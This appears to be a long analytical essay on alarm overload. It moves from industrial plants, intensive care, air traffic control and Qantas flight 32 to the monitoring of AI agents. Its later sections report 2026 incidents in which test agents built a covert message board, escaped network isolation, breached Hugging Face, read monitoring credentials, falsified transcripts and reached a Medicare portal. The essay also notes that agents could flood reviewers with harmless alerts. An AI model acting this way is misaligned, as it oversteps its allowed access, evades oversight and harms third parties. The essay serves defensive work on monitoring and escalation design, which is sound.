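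The Chemical Processing article concludes that the industry's limits look conservative and that experienced operators could probably handle more alarms. But it acknowledges that the participants had nothing else to do. At 26 seconds per alarm, a person can handle 23 alarms in ten minutes with no other duties, or about 11 if telephone calls and control adjustments take up half the time. The limit of ten in ten minutes therefore looks about right for an operator with a normal amount of other work. The article doesn't give the number of participants, and the consortium that commissioned the work includes operating companies, which would presumably welcome looser limits.

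Real alarm floods can be much worse than laboratory ones. The alarm rate in the last minutes at Milford Haven was more than eight times the highest rate in the professional study, or over four times if the two operators shared the alarms equally. Better displays might help at moderate rates, and Laberge, Bullemer and colleagues argue in *Addressing alarm flood situations in the process industries* (2014) that existing alarm lists don't fully meet operators' needs during upsets. But in the Louisiana experiments, grouping alarms by priority helped the professionals less than the students, although 80% of the professionals preferred it, so operators' preferences are a poor substitute for measuring how quickly they respond.

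### False alarms in intensive care

In 2010 the American press reported that a hospital patient had died after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators blamed alarm fatigue, in which people who hear too many false or unimportant alarms stop paying attention to them. Unlike inattentional deafness, alarm fatigue builds up over weeks or years and can affect someone who isn't busy when the alarm sounds. The remedies differ too, since extra staff would do little for a nurse who has learned that the alarms rarely signal a real problem.

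For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 a day for each occupied bed. A nurse looking after two average patients would hear one about every four minutes.

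Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. This figure covers only those six types at one hospital, so it doesn't apply to all 2.5 million alarms. One patient, whose heart produced weak signals at most of the electrodes, accounted for 45% of the alarms they checked. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

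False alarm rates varied widely around the average. About 97% of alarms for ventricular bradycardia, a slow heart rhythm, were false, compared with 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping blood. A nurse who had learned to dismiss all heart alarms would be wrong about roughly two-thirds of those for ventricular fibrillation, one of the deadliest conditions on the list.

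Many true alarms also needed no response. Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, after excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend drug treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. They were among about 3,500 alarms of the same type, so roughly one in 300 called for urgent treatment.

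The hospital's own settings caused some of the noise. The manufacturer's default for accelerated ventricular rhythm was a silent message, but the hospital had made it audible. The alarm sounded 4,361 times in the month, and even when it was correct, the rhythm needed no drug treatment according to guidelines. One patient set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. The patient had a known irregular rhythm and a heart rate of 130 to 135, but nobody had raised the alarm limit of 130. Changing a few settings would have removed many of these alarms without requiring more attention from nurses.

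Drew and colleagues counted alarms but didn't measure how nurses responded to them. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* measured intensive care nurses' responses before and after they received a training manual. The nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before and 46.9% after, so training helped a little, but more than half of the responses were still ineffective. A response counted as ineffective if, for example, the nurse silenced the alarm without investigating it. Some of these may have been reasonable, since a nurse can often see that a patient has merely moved.

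*Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, reports that intensive care nurses spend 35% of their working time reacting to alarms. In the queueing model, alarms alone would give a nurse a utilisation of 35%, before counting medicines, procedures and conversations with relatives.

### False alarms and misses in the laboratory

Making an alarm more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested which error harms the user more. They asked 32 students to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students had to press a key whenever the gauge went outside a changing safe range. For three of the four groups, an automated aid spoke a warning when it detected an out-of-range reading.

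Each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge failed in half of them. The table shows how quickly each group responded to failures that the aid correctly announced. For the group without an aid, it shows how quickly students responded in the corresponding trials.

| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Average response time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | – | 0.91 s |
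| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 s |

Students whose aid gave false alarms took almost twice as long to respond as students with no aid, because they had learned to check the gauge before they believed a warning. Students whose aid often missed failures responded very quickly when it did warn them, because its warnings were always right.

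Dixon and colleagues distinguish compliance, acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, assuming that all is well while it is silent. In theory, false alarms should weaken only compliance, and misses only reliance. Misses did weaken only reliance. But students who received false alarms also did worse at the joystick task than those with the perfect aid, even while the alarm was silent. They seem to have decided that the aid was generally unreliable and kept looking at the gauge, although the aid never missed a failure.

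This is good evidence that false alarms do harm beyond the time people spend dismissing them. But each group had at most eight students, and the study doesn't support the broader conclusion that designers should always prefer misses to false alarms. The students could read the gauge themselves, so when the aid missed a failure, they wrongly accepted its silence only 5% of the time. FirstEnergy's operators weren't in the habit of checking for themselves when their alarms went silent.

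The experiment also made failures unrealistically common, with one in half of all trials. As a result, most of the aid's warnings were true, even though it gave a false alarm in 80% of the trials without a failure. If only one trial in 100 had included a failure, about one in 80 warnings from the same aid would have been true. The laboratory results may therefore understate how quickly people lose trust in an alarm for a rare event.

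### Why controllers kept responding

Air traffic controllers also get many false alarms. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in American centres handling high-altitude traffic were nuisance alerts, as were 44% of those near airports. The highest rate was in a West African system, where experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*. That study surveyed 26 controllers about the effects, which is weak evidence of how they would respond to a real conflict.

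In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) used radar records surrounding 497 conflict alerts at five facilities to check whether an aircraft changed its path, how soon it did so, and whether the aircraft got too close to each other. They judged 47% of the alerts to be false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not miss or delay responses to true ones more often, so there was no sign of a "cry wolf" effect.

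This seems to contradict the student experiment, in which almost the same share of warnings, 44%, was false. The results probably differ because of what else people could see. Watching aircraft is a controller's main job, and the controllers often acted before the alert, so an alert mostly confirmed what they already knew. The students had to look away from the joystick task and read a difficult gauge to find out whether a warning was true, so each false alarm disrupted their work more.

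Nurses are more like the students in this respect, because a nurse attending to one patient isn't watching another patient's heart trace and has to stop work to check it. An alarm that is false nine times out of ten will therefore probably do more harm in intensive care than in a radar room, even if nurses are just as conscientious as controllers.

The radar study also compared only five facilities, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and it had no facility without false alerts for comparison. More importantly, its result depends partly on controllers who had already seen the conflict, whereas a backup alarm matters most when the controller hasn't. The study's 497 mostly routine alerts don't rule out the possibility that frequent earlier alerts had dulled the controller's response before the Washington collision, though the collision alone can't show that they had.

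### Qantas flight 32

The radar study has a clear advantage over accident reports because it included alerts that ended harmlessly. Investigators usually study an overloaded crew only after something has gone badly wrong. Qantas flight 32 is a useful exception because its crew faced a very heavy load and landed safely.

On 4 November 2010, an engine on an Airbus A380 burst about four minutes after take-off from Singapore, with 469 people on board. Debris cut or damaged about 650 wires and affected the hydraulics, electrical power, brakes, flight controls and fuel system. The aircraft's central display, which shows faults and the steps for dealing with them, began to show a long series of messages. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report (ATSB, 2013) describes how the crew dealt with them.

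The five pilots in the cockpit were the captain, the first officer, a relief pilot, a captain training to assess other pilots, and a more senior captain supervising that training. The captain flew the aircraft, mostly on autopilot, and told the first officer to work through the procedures. The relief pilot went into the cabin to look at the damage, where a passenger who was also a Qantas pilot pointed out a tail-camera view of fuel leaking from the left wing.

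The aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so the crew decided against returning immediately. They told air traffic control that they needed about 30 minutes and flew a holding pattern within reach of the airport, but the initial procedures took about 50 minutes. They also chose not to follow instructions to transfer any more fuel between tanks, because they weren't sure that the fuel system was intact. They landed an hour and three quarters after the engine failed and stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway, with no reported injuries on board.

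The extra pilots helped, but time was at least as important. Five people could not have done 50 minutes of procedures in the 43 seconds the Zurich controller had left when he gave his instruction. Operators can sometimes gain time by putting a system into a safe state before they try to diagnose the fault. The crew at Three Mile Island couldn't do this, because their reactor kept losing water while they worked.

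Some warnings also failed to get through on flight 32. The cabin crew saw the damaged wing and leaking fuel and tried to call the captain, but the flight crew did not respond. The airline sent the pilots a message about the faults, which they only had time to acknowledge. If the aircraft had crashed, an investigator might well have listed the unanswered calls among the causes. They did no harm because the relief pilot went to look and landing was still more than an hour away.

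Studying only accidents can make a factor look like a major cause when it is just as common in emergencies that end safely. Suppose that important calls go unanswered in nine out of ten accidents. If they also go unanswered in nine out of ten emergencies that end safely, they don't explain why some emergencies turn into accidents. Answering the calls might still be worthwhile, but an investigator would need to study both accidents and safe outcomes to know how much difference it makes.

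Famous successes are also a biased sample. People remember flight 32 because the damage was spectacular and the crew coped. Nobody can rerun the flight to see whether two or three pilots would have managed. The bureau found that the flight and cabin crews worked as a competent team, but most of its analysis deals with how the engine ended up with a defective oil pipe. A fairer test would compare many serious emergencies, including those that ended well, by the number of people available and the time they had.

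### From cockpits and hospitals to AI monitoring

None of these experiments involved people supervising AI agents, so applying the results to that job takes some judgment. The limits on attention probably carry over, because they come from the person rather than the aeroplane. An engineer absorbed in fixing one fault could easily miss a notification about another. But a written alert stays in the queue after its sound has stopped, so the engineer has a second chance to notice it, unlike a pilot who misses a brief chirp.

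The numerical limits don't transfer well to checking AI agents. The professionals handled a pipeline alarm in less than half a minute, but someone checking an agent may have to read a long record of its reasoning and actions. If this takes ten minutes on average, one reviewer can handle six alerts an hour. Even at three an hour, the average time from alert to completed review would be 20 minutes under the simple queueing model. Ten alerts in ten minutes would not yet count as a flood under industrial standards, but they would mean 100 minutes of work.

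How false alarms affect trust probably depends on what the reviewer can see without the monitor. A reviewer who follows a few agents closely is much like the controllers, who kept responding although almost half of their alerts were false. One responsible for thousands of agents sees little beyond what the monitor reports and has to stop and investigate each alert, as the students and nurses did. This reviewer also has no separate gauge to check if the monitor misses something, so misses could well do more harm than false alarms, the reverse of the experimental finding.

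A capable AI agent might also learn which actions set off alarms and change its behavior in response, and an attacker could deliberately trigger harmless alerts to keep the reviewer busy. The cockpit and hospital studies can't show how well people cope with this, because their alarms came from weather, machines and sick patients, which don't adapt to being monitored.

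## OpenAI's alerts before and after the Hugging Face intrusion, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software, and many of them were looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since late May and responded to some of them, but they didn't shut the test down until 19 July, about a week after the worst of the attack.

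The published reports describe people in different parts of OpenAI who each knew something important, uncertainty about who should stop a test, and monitors that nobody had switched on for these evaluations. The reports do not show that responders were overloaded, and they don't include how many people were on call or how many other alerts those people were handling.

### Warnings in May, June and July

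Most of what is known about the early warnings comes from a technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. Many of the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. But they shared Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages, and on 12 May one agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found these notes and added their own, which turned the service into a message board. By 26 May agents had also found a way onto the internet. Around that time an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed the forbidden internet access. The report doesn't say whom the team told.

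On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI that something was probing its internal research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI gives no reason, but ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so signs of an attack may have looked like part of the test. The evening before, agents had created two administrator accounts for themselves on Artifactory. The earliest date the report gives for responders finding an unauthorised account is 5 July.

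Late on 4 July the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it crashed. Responders opened a security incident the next day, found that agents had taken administrator-level control, and had a rebuilt service online about five and a half hours later. They worked quickly, but they dealt with a compromised server rather than with agents that were cooperating against the rules. OpenAI says the leaders of the response did not realize that the message board existed or that the agents' communication was significant. The rebuild also happened to erase the board, which was an obvious sign of the larger problem.

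The cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, and that afternoon they started a new message board.

### The attack and the alert that came eight days later

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the best independent account of what the agents did next. Two of the three investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises and estimate that about 1,200 agents posted over 70,000 messages and files on the main board between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, and that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. More than 50 agents found the board within a few hours of its first message.

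That is an average of roughly 570 messages an hour. At ten seconds each, a person would need over an hour and a half to read one hour's messages, so human reviewers could not have followed the board without software to summarise it.

OpenAI's agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 on 11 July. By the next day they had administrator-level access to several groups of its servers. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

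The alert that led to containment came at 12:03 on 19 July, more than eight days after the first breach. By then the agents had turned to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and a security tool raised the alert over unusual activity involving Artifactory accounts, not over the attack on Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and they contacted Hugging Face the same day.

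In those five and a half hours the agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and similar credentials, including some for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The report doesn't describe agents using them to interfere with the tool, but the episode shows how an attack could disable the alarm meant to detect it. This would be a common-cause failure, and worse than a power cut because the agents could choose when it happens.

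OpenAI's response was outside the scope of the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, so the history of who saw which warning comes mostly from OpenAI's own account. The company says outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated its key findings.

### Where the response failed

By the evening of 5 July, people at OpenAI had seen agents talking to each other, reaching the internet, probing the internal network and taking over a shared server. The published accounts don't show that anyone knew all four facts, which together would have been a strong reason to keep the evaluations off. FirstEnergy had a similar problem in 2003, when each of its operators took calls about failing lines and few of the clues reached the others. OpenAI had much more time to put the clues together, about six weeks from the first sighting to the resumption of testing on 7 July.

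It is also unclear who could have ordered a stop. On 27 June the on-call staff "advised" against stopping, and the technical report doesn't say who made the decision. OpenAI now plans to define who can pause or end an activity and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the earlier arrangements were unclear.

The third failure, and the hardest to excuse, is that OpenAI did not run its existing chain-of-thought monitors on these evaluations. The monitors check the text in which a model reasons before it acts. They already covered many of OpenAI's large training runs and most internal use of coding agents, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had a good reason to switch off safeguards that block dangerous behaviour, since it wanted to measure what the models could do. But a monitor that only reads and raises alerts would not have lowered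 their scores. Tests with fewer safeguards need closer monitoring than usual, but OpenAI monitored these less closely.

OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ slightly on how much blame the company accepts. The technical report says some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the shorter article says they "should have". The article's wording fits the evidence better, particularly for the 27 June alert, which responders had correctly traced to its source.

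### The 30-minute rules

On 18 August, OpenAI announced new monitoring rules for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July attack. The rules cover all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) that involve tools. For Astra, a newer model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities, they also cover all other use with tools.

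OpenAI's alerts begin with small classifiers that check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events. The system increases the computing needed for the activity it monitors by an estimated 20%.

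OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. The most serious alerts, such as those about a breach of a critical security boundary, page responders at any hour. If the responders can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In August the company was still building a system to end an evaluation automatically when nobody answers a page.

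The second half-hour is the biggest improvement. On 27 June, staff could let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false, which they could not have done because the agents were probing the network. This assumes that the alert would have been rated among the most severe. With a lower rating, staff would have had much the same choice as before.

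The rule could also work fairly well under overload. Suppose one responder gets one page an hour and needs an average of 20 minutes to investigate each. In the simple queueing model, 37% of pages would still take longer than 30 minutes from arrival to completion. With two pages an hour, 61% would. The responder should pause all of those runs under the rule, so a long queue delays research rather than letting dangerous runs continue. But a responder who is busy with another page still has to press the button, and one who keeps pausing harmless experiments will come under pressure to call alerts false more quickly. The technical report gives no figures for how often pages arrive or how many are false.

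### How much can happen in an hour

If everyone meets both limits, the rules allow up to an hour between the system flagging a concern and the pause. They don't limit how long the system may take to detect the activity, and carrying out the pause also takes time. Without automatic termination, a run could continue indefinitely if nobody answers the page.

The table uses times from OpenAI's timeline to show the effect of an hour's delay. It assumes that a monitor would have flagged the first event in each row immediately and that the pause would have come exactly one hour later.

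| Date | First event | Later event | Time between them | Would the pause have come first? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 May | Agents write a file to an outside platform | Their relay to the internet works | 49 min | No |
| 26 June | Agents get administrator access to Artifactory | They create a second administrator account | 22 min | No |
| 10–11 July | Agents find 14 working Hugging Face credentials | Hugging Face's systems first disclose confidential data | 18 h 57 min | Yes |
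| 11 July | Hugging Face's systems first disclose confidential data | Agents share its production credentials on the board | 26 min | No |
| 11 July | Agents first run a command on a Hugging Face server | They retrieve cloud credentials taken from its servers | 1 h 51 min | Yes |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security tool raises an alert | Agents read 956 secrets | 2 h 40 min | Yes |

Responding within an hour can therefore interrupt an attack that takes days, but it is too slow to prevent many of the individual steps. Once agents have shared a working password, pausing the run that found it doesn't stop the others from using it. On 19 July the alert had already gone out, so only the second half-hour would have applied, with a pause due by 12:33. The actual response started about five hours later.

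Responders also have to pause all the agents involved. The roughly 700 that attacked Hugging Face worked in separate runs and shared what they found, so pausing only the run named in an alert would have left most of them running. OpenAI says it is developing a tool that can halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task. In an attack like July's, this tool could help more than shortening either time limit by a few minutes.

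### Would the new monitor have caught it?

OpenAI says that if its current chain-of-thought monitor had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That page would have come before the agents found the 14 credentials, so even a slow response could have prevented the breach if it stopped all the agents involved.

OpenAI made this claim after it knew what had happened. The company says that, for its retrospective reviews, it used hindsight to make its monitoring better at spotting the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the deployed monitor includes those improvements, catching July's agents is weaker evidence that it would catch behaviour it had not been adjusted to detect. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check the claim.

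Replaying known bad behaviour also doesn't show how many false alarms the monitor would have raised. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and most of the agents never used the message board. If 20,000 agents behaved properly and the monitor had wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would have sent 200 false pages. Reviewing those at 20 minutes each would have taken about 67 hours. A genuine page mixed in with them might have had no more effect than the alert on 27 June.

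Still, the claim is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, and some noted that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. A monitor that read this reasoning would probably have noticed something wrong. It is much less certain that the responders would have understood the page and stopped every run in time.

### The run that did not stop in September

On 20 September, an agent in a training run was supposed to find out who had written a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the network restrictions and began sending questions to a public chatbot. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian account of OpenAI's incident report, says the monitor detected this about 15 minutes after the agent reached the outside service. A human reviewer began looking at the alert three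 minutes later.

The alert took half the time that OpenAI's goal allows, and a reviewer started work within three minutes, so the reviewer was probably not struggling with a long queue. But the run continued for about another two and a half hours.

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that an automatic shutdown should have ended the run but didn't, which left people unsure whether the run was supposed to end. Somebody eventually stopped it by hand. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) also attributes the delay in stopping the run to a failure of the automatic shutdown system.

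The August rules cover this kind of training run if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. That seems likely, because OpenAI went on to pause "all other" training of its most capable models. If the alert also had the highest severity, the reviewer should have paused the run within 30 minutes, or about 48 minutes after the agent got out. The run continued for about 2 hours and 48 minutes after the escape, two hours too long.

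Automation seems to have made the human decision harder here. If people expect a system to stop dangerous runs, they may take a run that is still going as evidence that it isn't dangerous. FirstEnergy's operators drew a similar conclusion when their alarms stayed silent. The August rule required a pause unless somebody could show that the alert was false, whatever the automatic system had done. Either the responders did not apply the rule or they did not think it covered this case.

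The agent did little harm with the extra time. After confirming that the chatbot was answering, it sent 18 more questions, most of them about the blog post. In July, though, agents had collected credentials from Hugging Face's servers less than two hours after running their first command on one of them.

OpenAI investigated further and found other cases in which agents had reached outside services by similar routes, and its monitors had not given all of them the expected severity. According to Mediafax, some reviews took an agent's failure to get the information it sought as a sign that it had not got out, even though its requests had already left the restricted environment. Under the 30-minute rules, only the most severe alerts bring a page and an expected pause, so an alert rated too low can fail to trigger either, however quickly the monitor raises it.

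### Changes since September

OpenAI responded by pausing all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the July attack had proved insufficient. The company then added two independent layers of blocking, each of which should prevent the same escape on its own, and reviewed its procedures for stopping a run.

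During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on 1 October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* says that OpenAI improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming, but gives no figure for how quickly staff can now stop a run. OpenAI also said the tests found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether a more difficult route exists.

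According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research said on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

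The July attack is another reason not to trust a clean record too much. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, so a transcript could show a different command from the one the agent ran. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders and monitors used. Both could be true if the monitors used a separate log. If they didn't, a responder with half an hour to decide whether an alert was false could easily have relied on a falsified transcript.

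OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes monitoring as one of several protections, along with restricted environments, blocking safeguards and training models to behave well. Stopping times from later alerts or unannounced drills would be better evidence that the problem of 20 September is solved.

### Telling the Australian government

OpenAI's 30-minute limits apply to its own staff, and people outside the company waited much longer to learn what its agents had done. On 18 June, according to Mediafax, an agent looking for information about public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It opened both public and private files. Australian authorities said it did not reach personal data and that the portal does not handle medical records or individual payments.

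OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, 54 days later, while reviewing its models' past activity. It informed the Australian government on 10 September, 30 days after that. Better monitoring might shorten the first delay, which was a failure of detection, but it would not have shortened the second, because OpenAI had already identified the incident. During those 30 days, the Australian government had no information from OpenAI that it could use to look for similar intrusions or check for itself what the agent had opened.

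OpenAI had moved much faster in July. It told the developer of Artifactory about a serious flaw within a day of opening the security incident, and contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the stolen credentials. It sent both notices during active emergencies, when it also needed the other company's help. OpenAI found the Medicare case in a review of old records that it expected to last for months. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The Australian notice may have been queued behind others, but the published accounts don't explain the delay.

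A backlog would be a good reason to handle cases involving governments and private files first, and to send a short notice before the investigation is complete. In its technical report, OpenAI promises to clarify who coordinates notices to affected parties "where appropriate", but the report sets no deadline for sending them.

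## Designing AI monitoring and escalation for heavy load

OpenAI's 30-minute rules limit how long staff may take to respond to an alert. Whether staff can meet the limit depends on how many alerts arrive and how long each one takes to check. The example below uses invented numbers to show how a good monitor can still produce more alerts than people can read.

### An example with 100,000 sessions a day

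Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day, and in ten of them an agent does something serious, such as breaking into another system. The monitor catches 90% of serious sessions, so it raises nine correct alerts a day and misses one. It also flags some of the 99,990 harmless sessions. A person needs ten minutes on average to check an alert.

| Share of harmless sessions flagged | False alerts a day | Real alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Hours of review a day |
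| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 47% | 3 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9 | 8% | 18 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% | 168 |

Even when a monitor wrongly flags only one harmless session in 1,000, about 11 in every 12 of its alerts are false because serious sessions are so rare. One reviewer on duty at all hours would have time for the 18 hours of review work each day, but in the simple queueing model an alert would still take an average of 41 minutes from arrival to completed review. A second reviewer sharing the queue would cut this to about 12 minutes.

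At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the work would fully occupy seven reviewers around the clock, so their backlog would never stabilize. With an eighth reviewer, the average wait before someone starts on an alert would be about six minutes. Covering one seat at all hours takes 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, so eight seats need about 34 people, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

Ten minutes per alert may also be optimistic. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes long-running agents whose steps looked acceptable individually but not as a sequence, so a reviewer may have to read an entire session. Real cases then need follow-up work. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) advises at most two incidents per 12-hour on-call shift, because each takes about six hours including follow-up. Nine real cases a day average 4.5 per shift,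 so a lone responder would have more than twice the recommended load even if the monitor never raised a false alarm.

Companies rarely publish real alert counts. LLMBase's *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment* cites OpenAI's March 2026 report that about 1,000 conversations with its internal coding agents had triggered moderate alerts that needed human review. Many came from deliberate tests, and none reached the highest severity. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about as long as reviewing one day's alerts in the noisiest version of the example. OpenAI's alerts were spread over a whole monitoring period, so the volume was probably manageable. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to many more training runs and evaluations.

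### When one cause sets off 1,200 alerts

Suppose a flaw in a shared service causes 1,200 agents to misbehave at once. About that many agents used the message board at OpenAI in July. Reviewing them one by one, at ten minutes each, would take 200 hours of work, so eight reviewers would need 25 hours even if no other cases came in.

Software can instead group the alerts into one incident. The cause won't be clear at first, but the software can look for something the sessions have in common, such as a service, an outside address or a task. Amazon uses a similar method for faults in its coding tool Kiro. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, explains that when ten AI agents detect the same incident, a shared tracker lets them file only one ticket with the team responsible.

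Grouping alerts carries the same risk as suppressing alarms in a plant, because an unrelated and more dangerous alert may end up in the group. Spot checks don't help much. If ten of the 1,200 agents are acting differently from the rest, a reviewer who reads 20 random sessions has only about a 15% chance of seeing any of them. The display should therefore list the agents whose actions differ from the others', and a new critical alert should page someone even if it belongs to an open incident.

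Larger groups should also get higher priority, since 1,200 agents doing something forbidden is much worse than one. Responders need a control that stops the whole group, like the company-wide tool OpenAI was developing in August. Without it, they would spend the reading time saved by grouping on stopping 1,200 sessions individually.

### From the first page to an automatic pause

Critical alerts need their own path to a responder. In Norway, calls from other police forces about Utøya competed with every other call to one officer. Suppose six alerts a day are critical and each takes 20 minutes to handle. A responder who handles nothing else is busy for two hours a day, so about one critical alert in 12 arrives while they are dealing with another. If a second responder is busy equally often, but at unrelated times, both are busy for about one critical alert in 144, or once every 24 days.

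The real figure would be worse because critical alerts tend to arrive at about the same time. Two engineers fixing the same fault in the same room may both be too busy to answer another alert, so the second responder should have different duties from the first, and ideally work in another time zone and use another telephone network.

The system also needs a rule for when neither of them answers. Without one, a warning can wait until the office opens, as Three Mile Island's did in 1979. A design for AI agents could use these limits:

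| Time after a critical alert | Situation | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 minutes | Alert arrives | Page the first responder |
| 5 minutes | No acknowledgement | Page the second responder |
| 10 minutes | Still no acknowledgement | Pause the agents automatically |
| 30 minutes | Someone acknowledged, but nobody has shown that the alert is false | Pause the agents automatically |

The 30-minute limit is needed because an acknowledgement proves only that somebody saw the page. FirstEnergy's computer staff answered their pages but did not restore the alarms, and OpenAI's September run continued for over two hours after a reviewer had picked up the alert.

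These limits start only when the monitor raises an alert, which took OpenAI's monitor about 15 minutes in September. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July attack with its newer monitors, they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their restricted environment. OpenAI ran this test itself, and nobody has published an independent check. Adding ten minutes for an unanswered page gives 25 to 40 minutes, which could be too slow for the fastest steps in OpenAI's timeline of the incident, which took 22 and 26 minutes.

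Faster detection would probably help more than shortening the limits further, which would make it hard for people to check anything. OpenAI's reviewing software checks frontier training runs and internal coding agents at the end of each turn, or when an agent condenses its earlier work to save space. The company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. A serious act just after a check could still go unseen for half an hour.

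Stopping the agents is now the quickest part. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on OpenAI's November safety measures, says that a research model's output must end within 35 seconds of a stop order, and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet during training. An automatic stop suits a rule this clear because nobody has to judge the context and the response is just as fast when many alerts arrive at once. The system should still page someone, because the shutdown that failed in September was automatic.

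### Who may press the button

It is still unclear who decided to let OpenAI's run continue after the alert of 27 June. OpenAI now lets responders who receive a critical page end the experiment. It is also writing a list of behaviours that require escalation, with a set response for each level of severity.

Everyone who may receive a critical page should be able to stop the agents without asking permission. A different person should approve the restart, because the responder who stopped the run may be under pressure to get it going again. Managers also have to accept mistaken stops without blaming anyone, because responders who have to justify each one at a meeting will be reluctant to stop the agents.

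OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams together. Paging all three makes it more likely that somebody awake will see the alert, but each team could assume another is handling the problem. One named person should be responsible for the alert until somebody else explicitly takes over.

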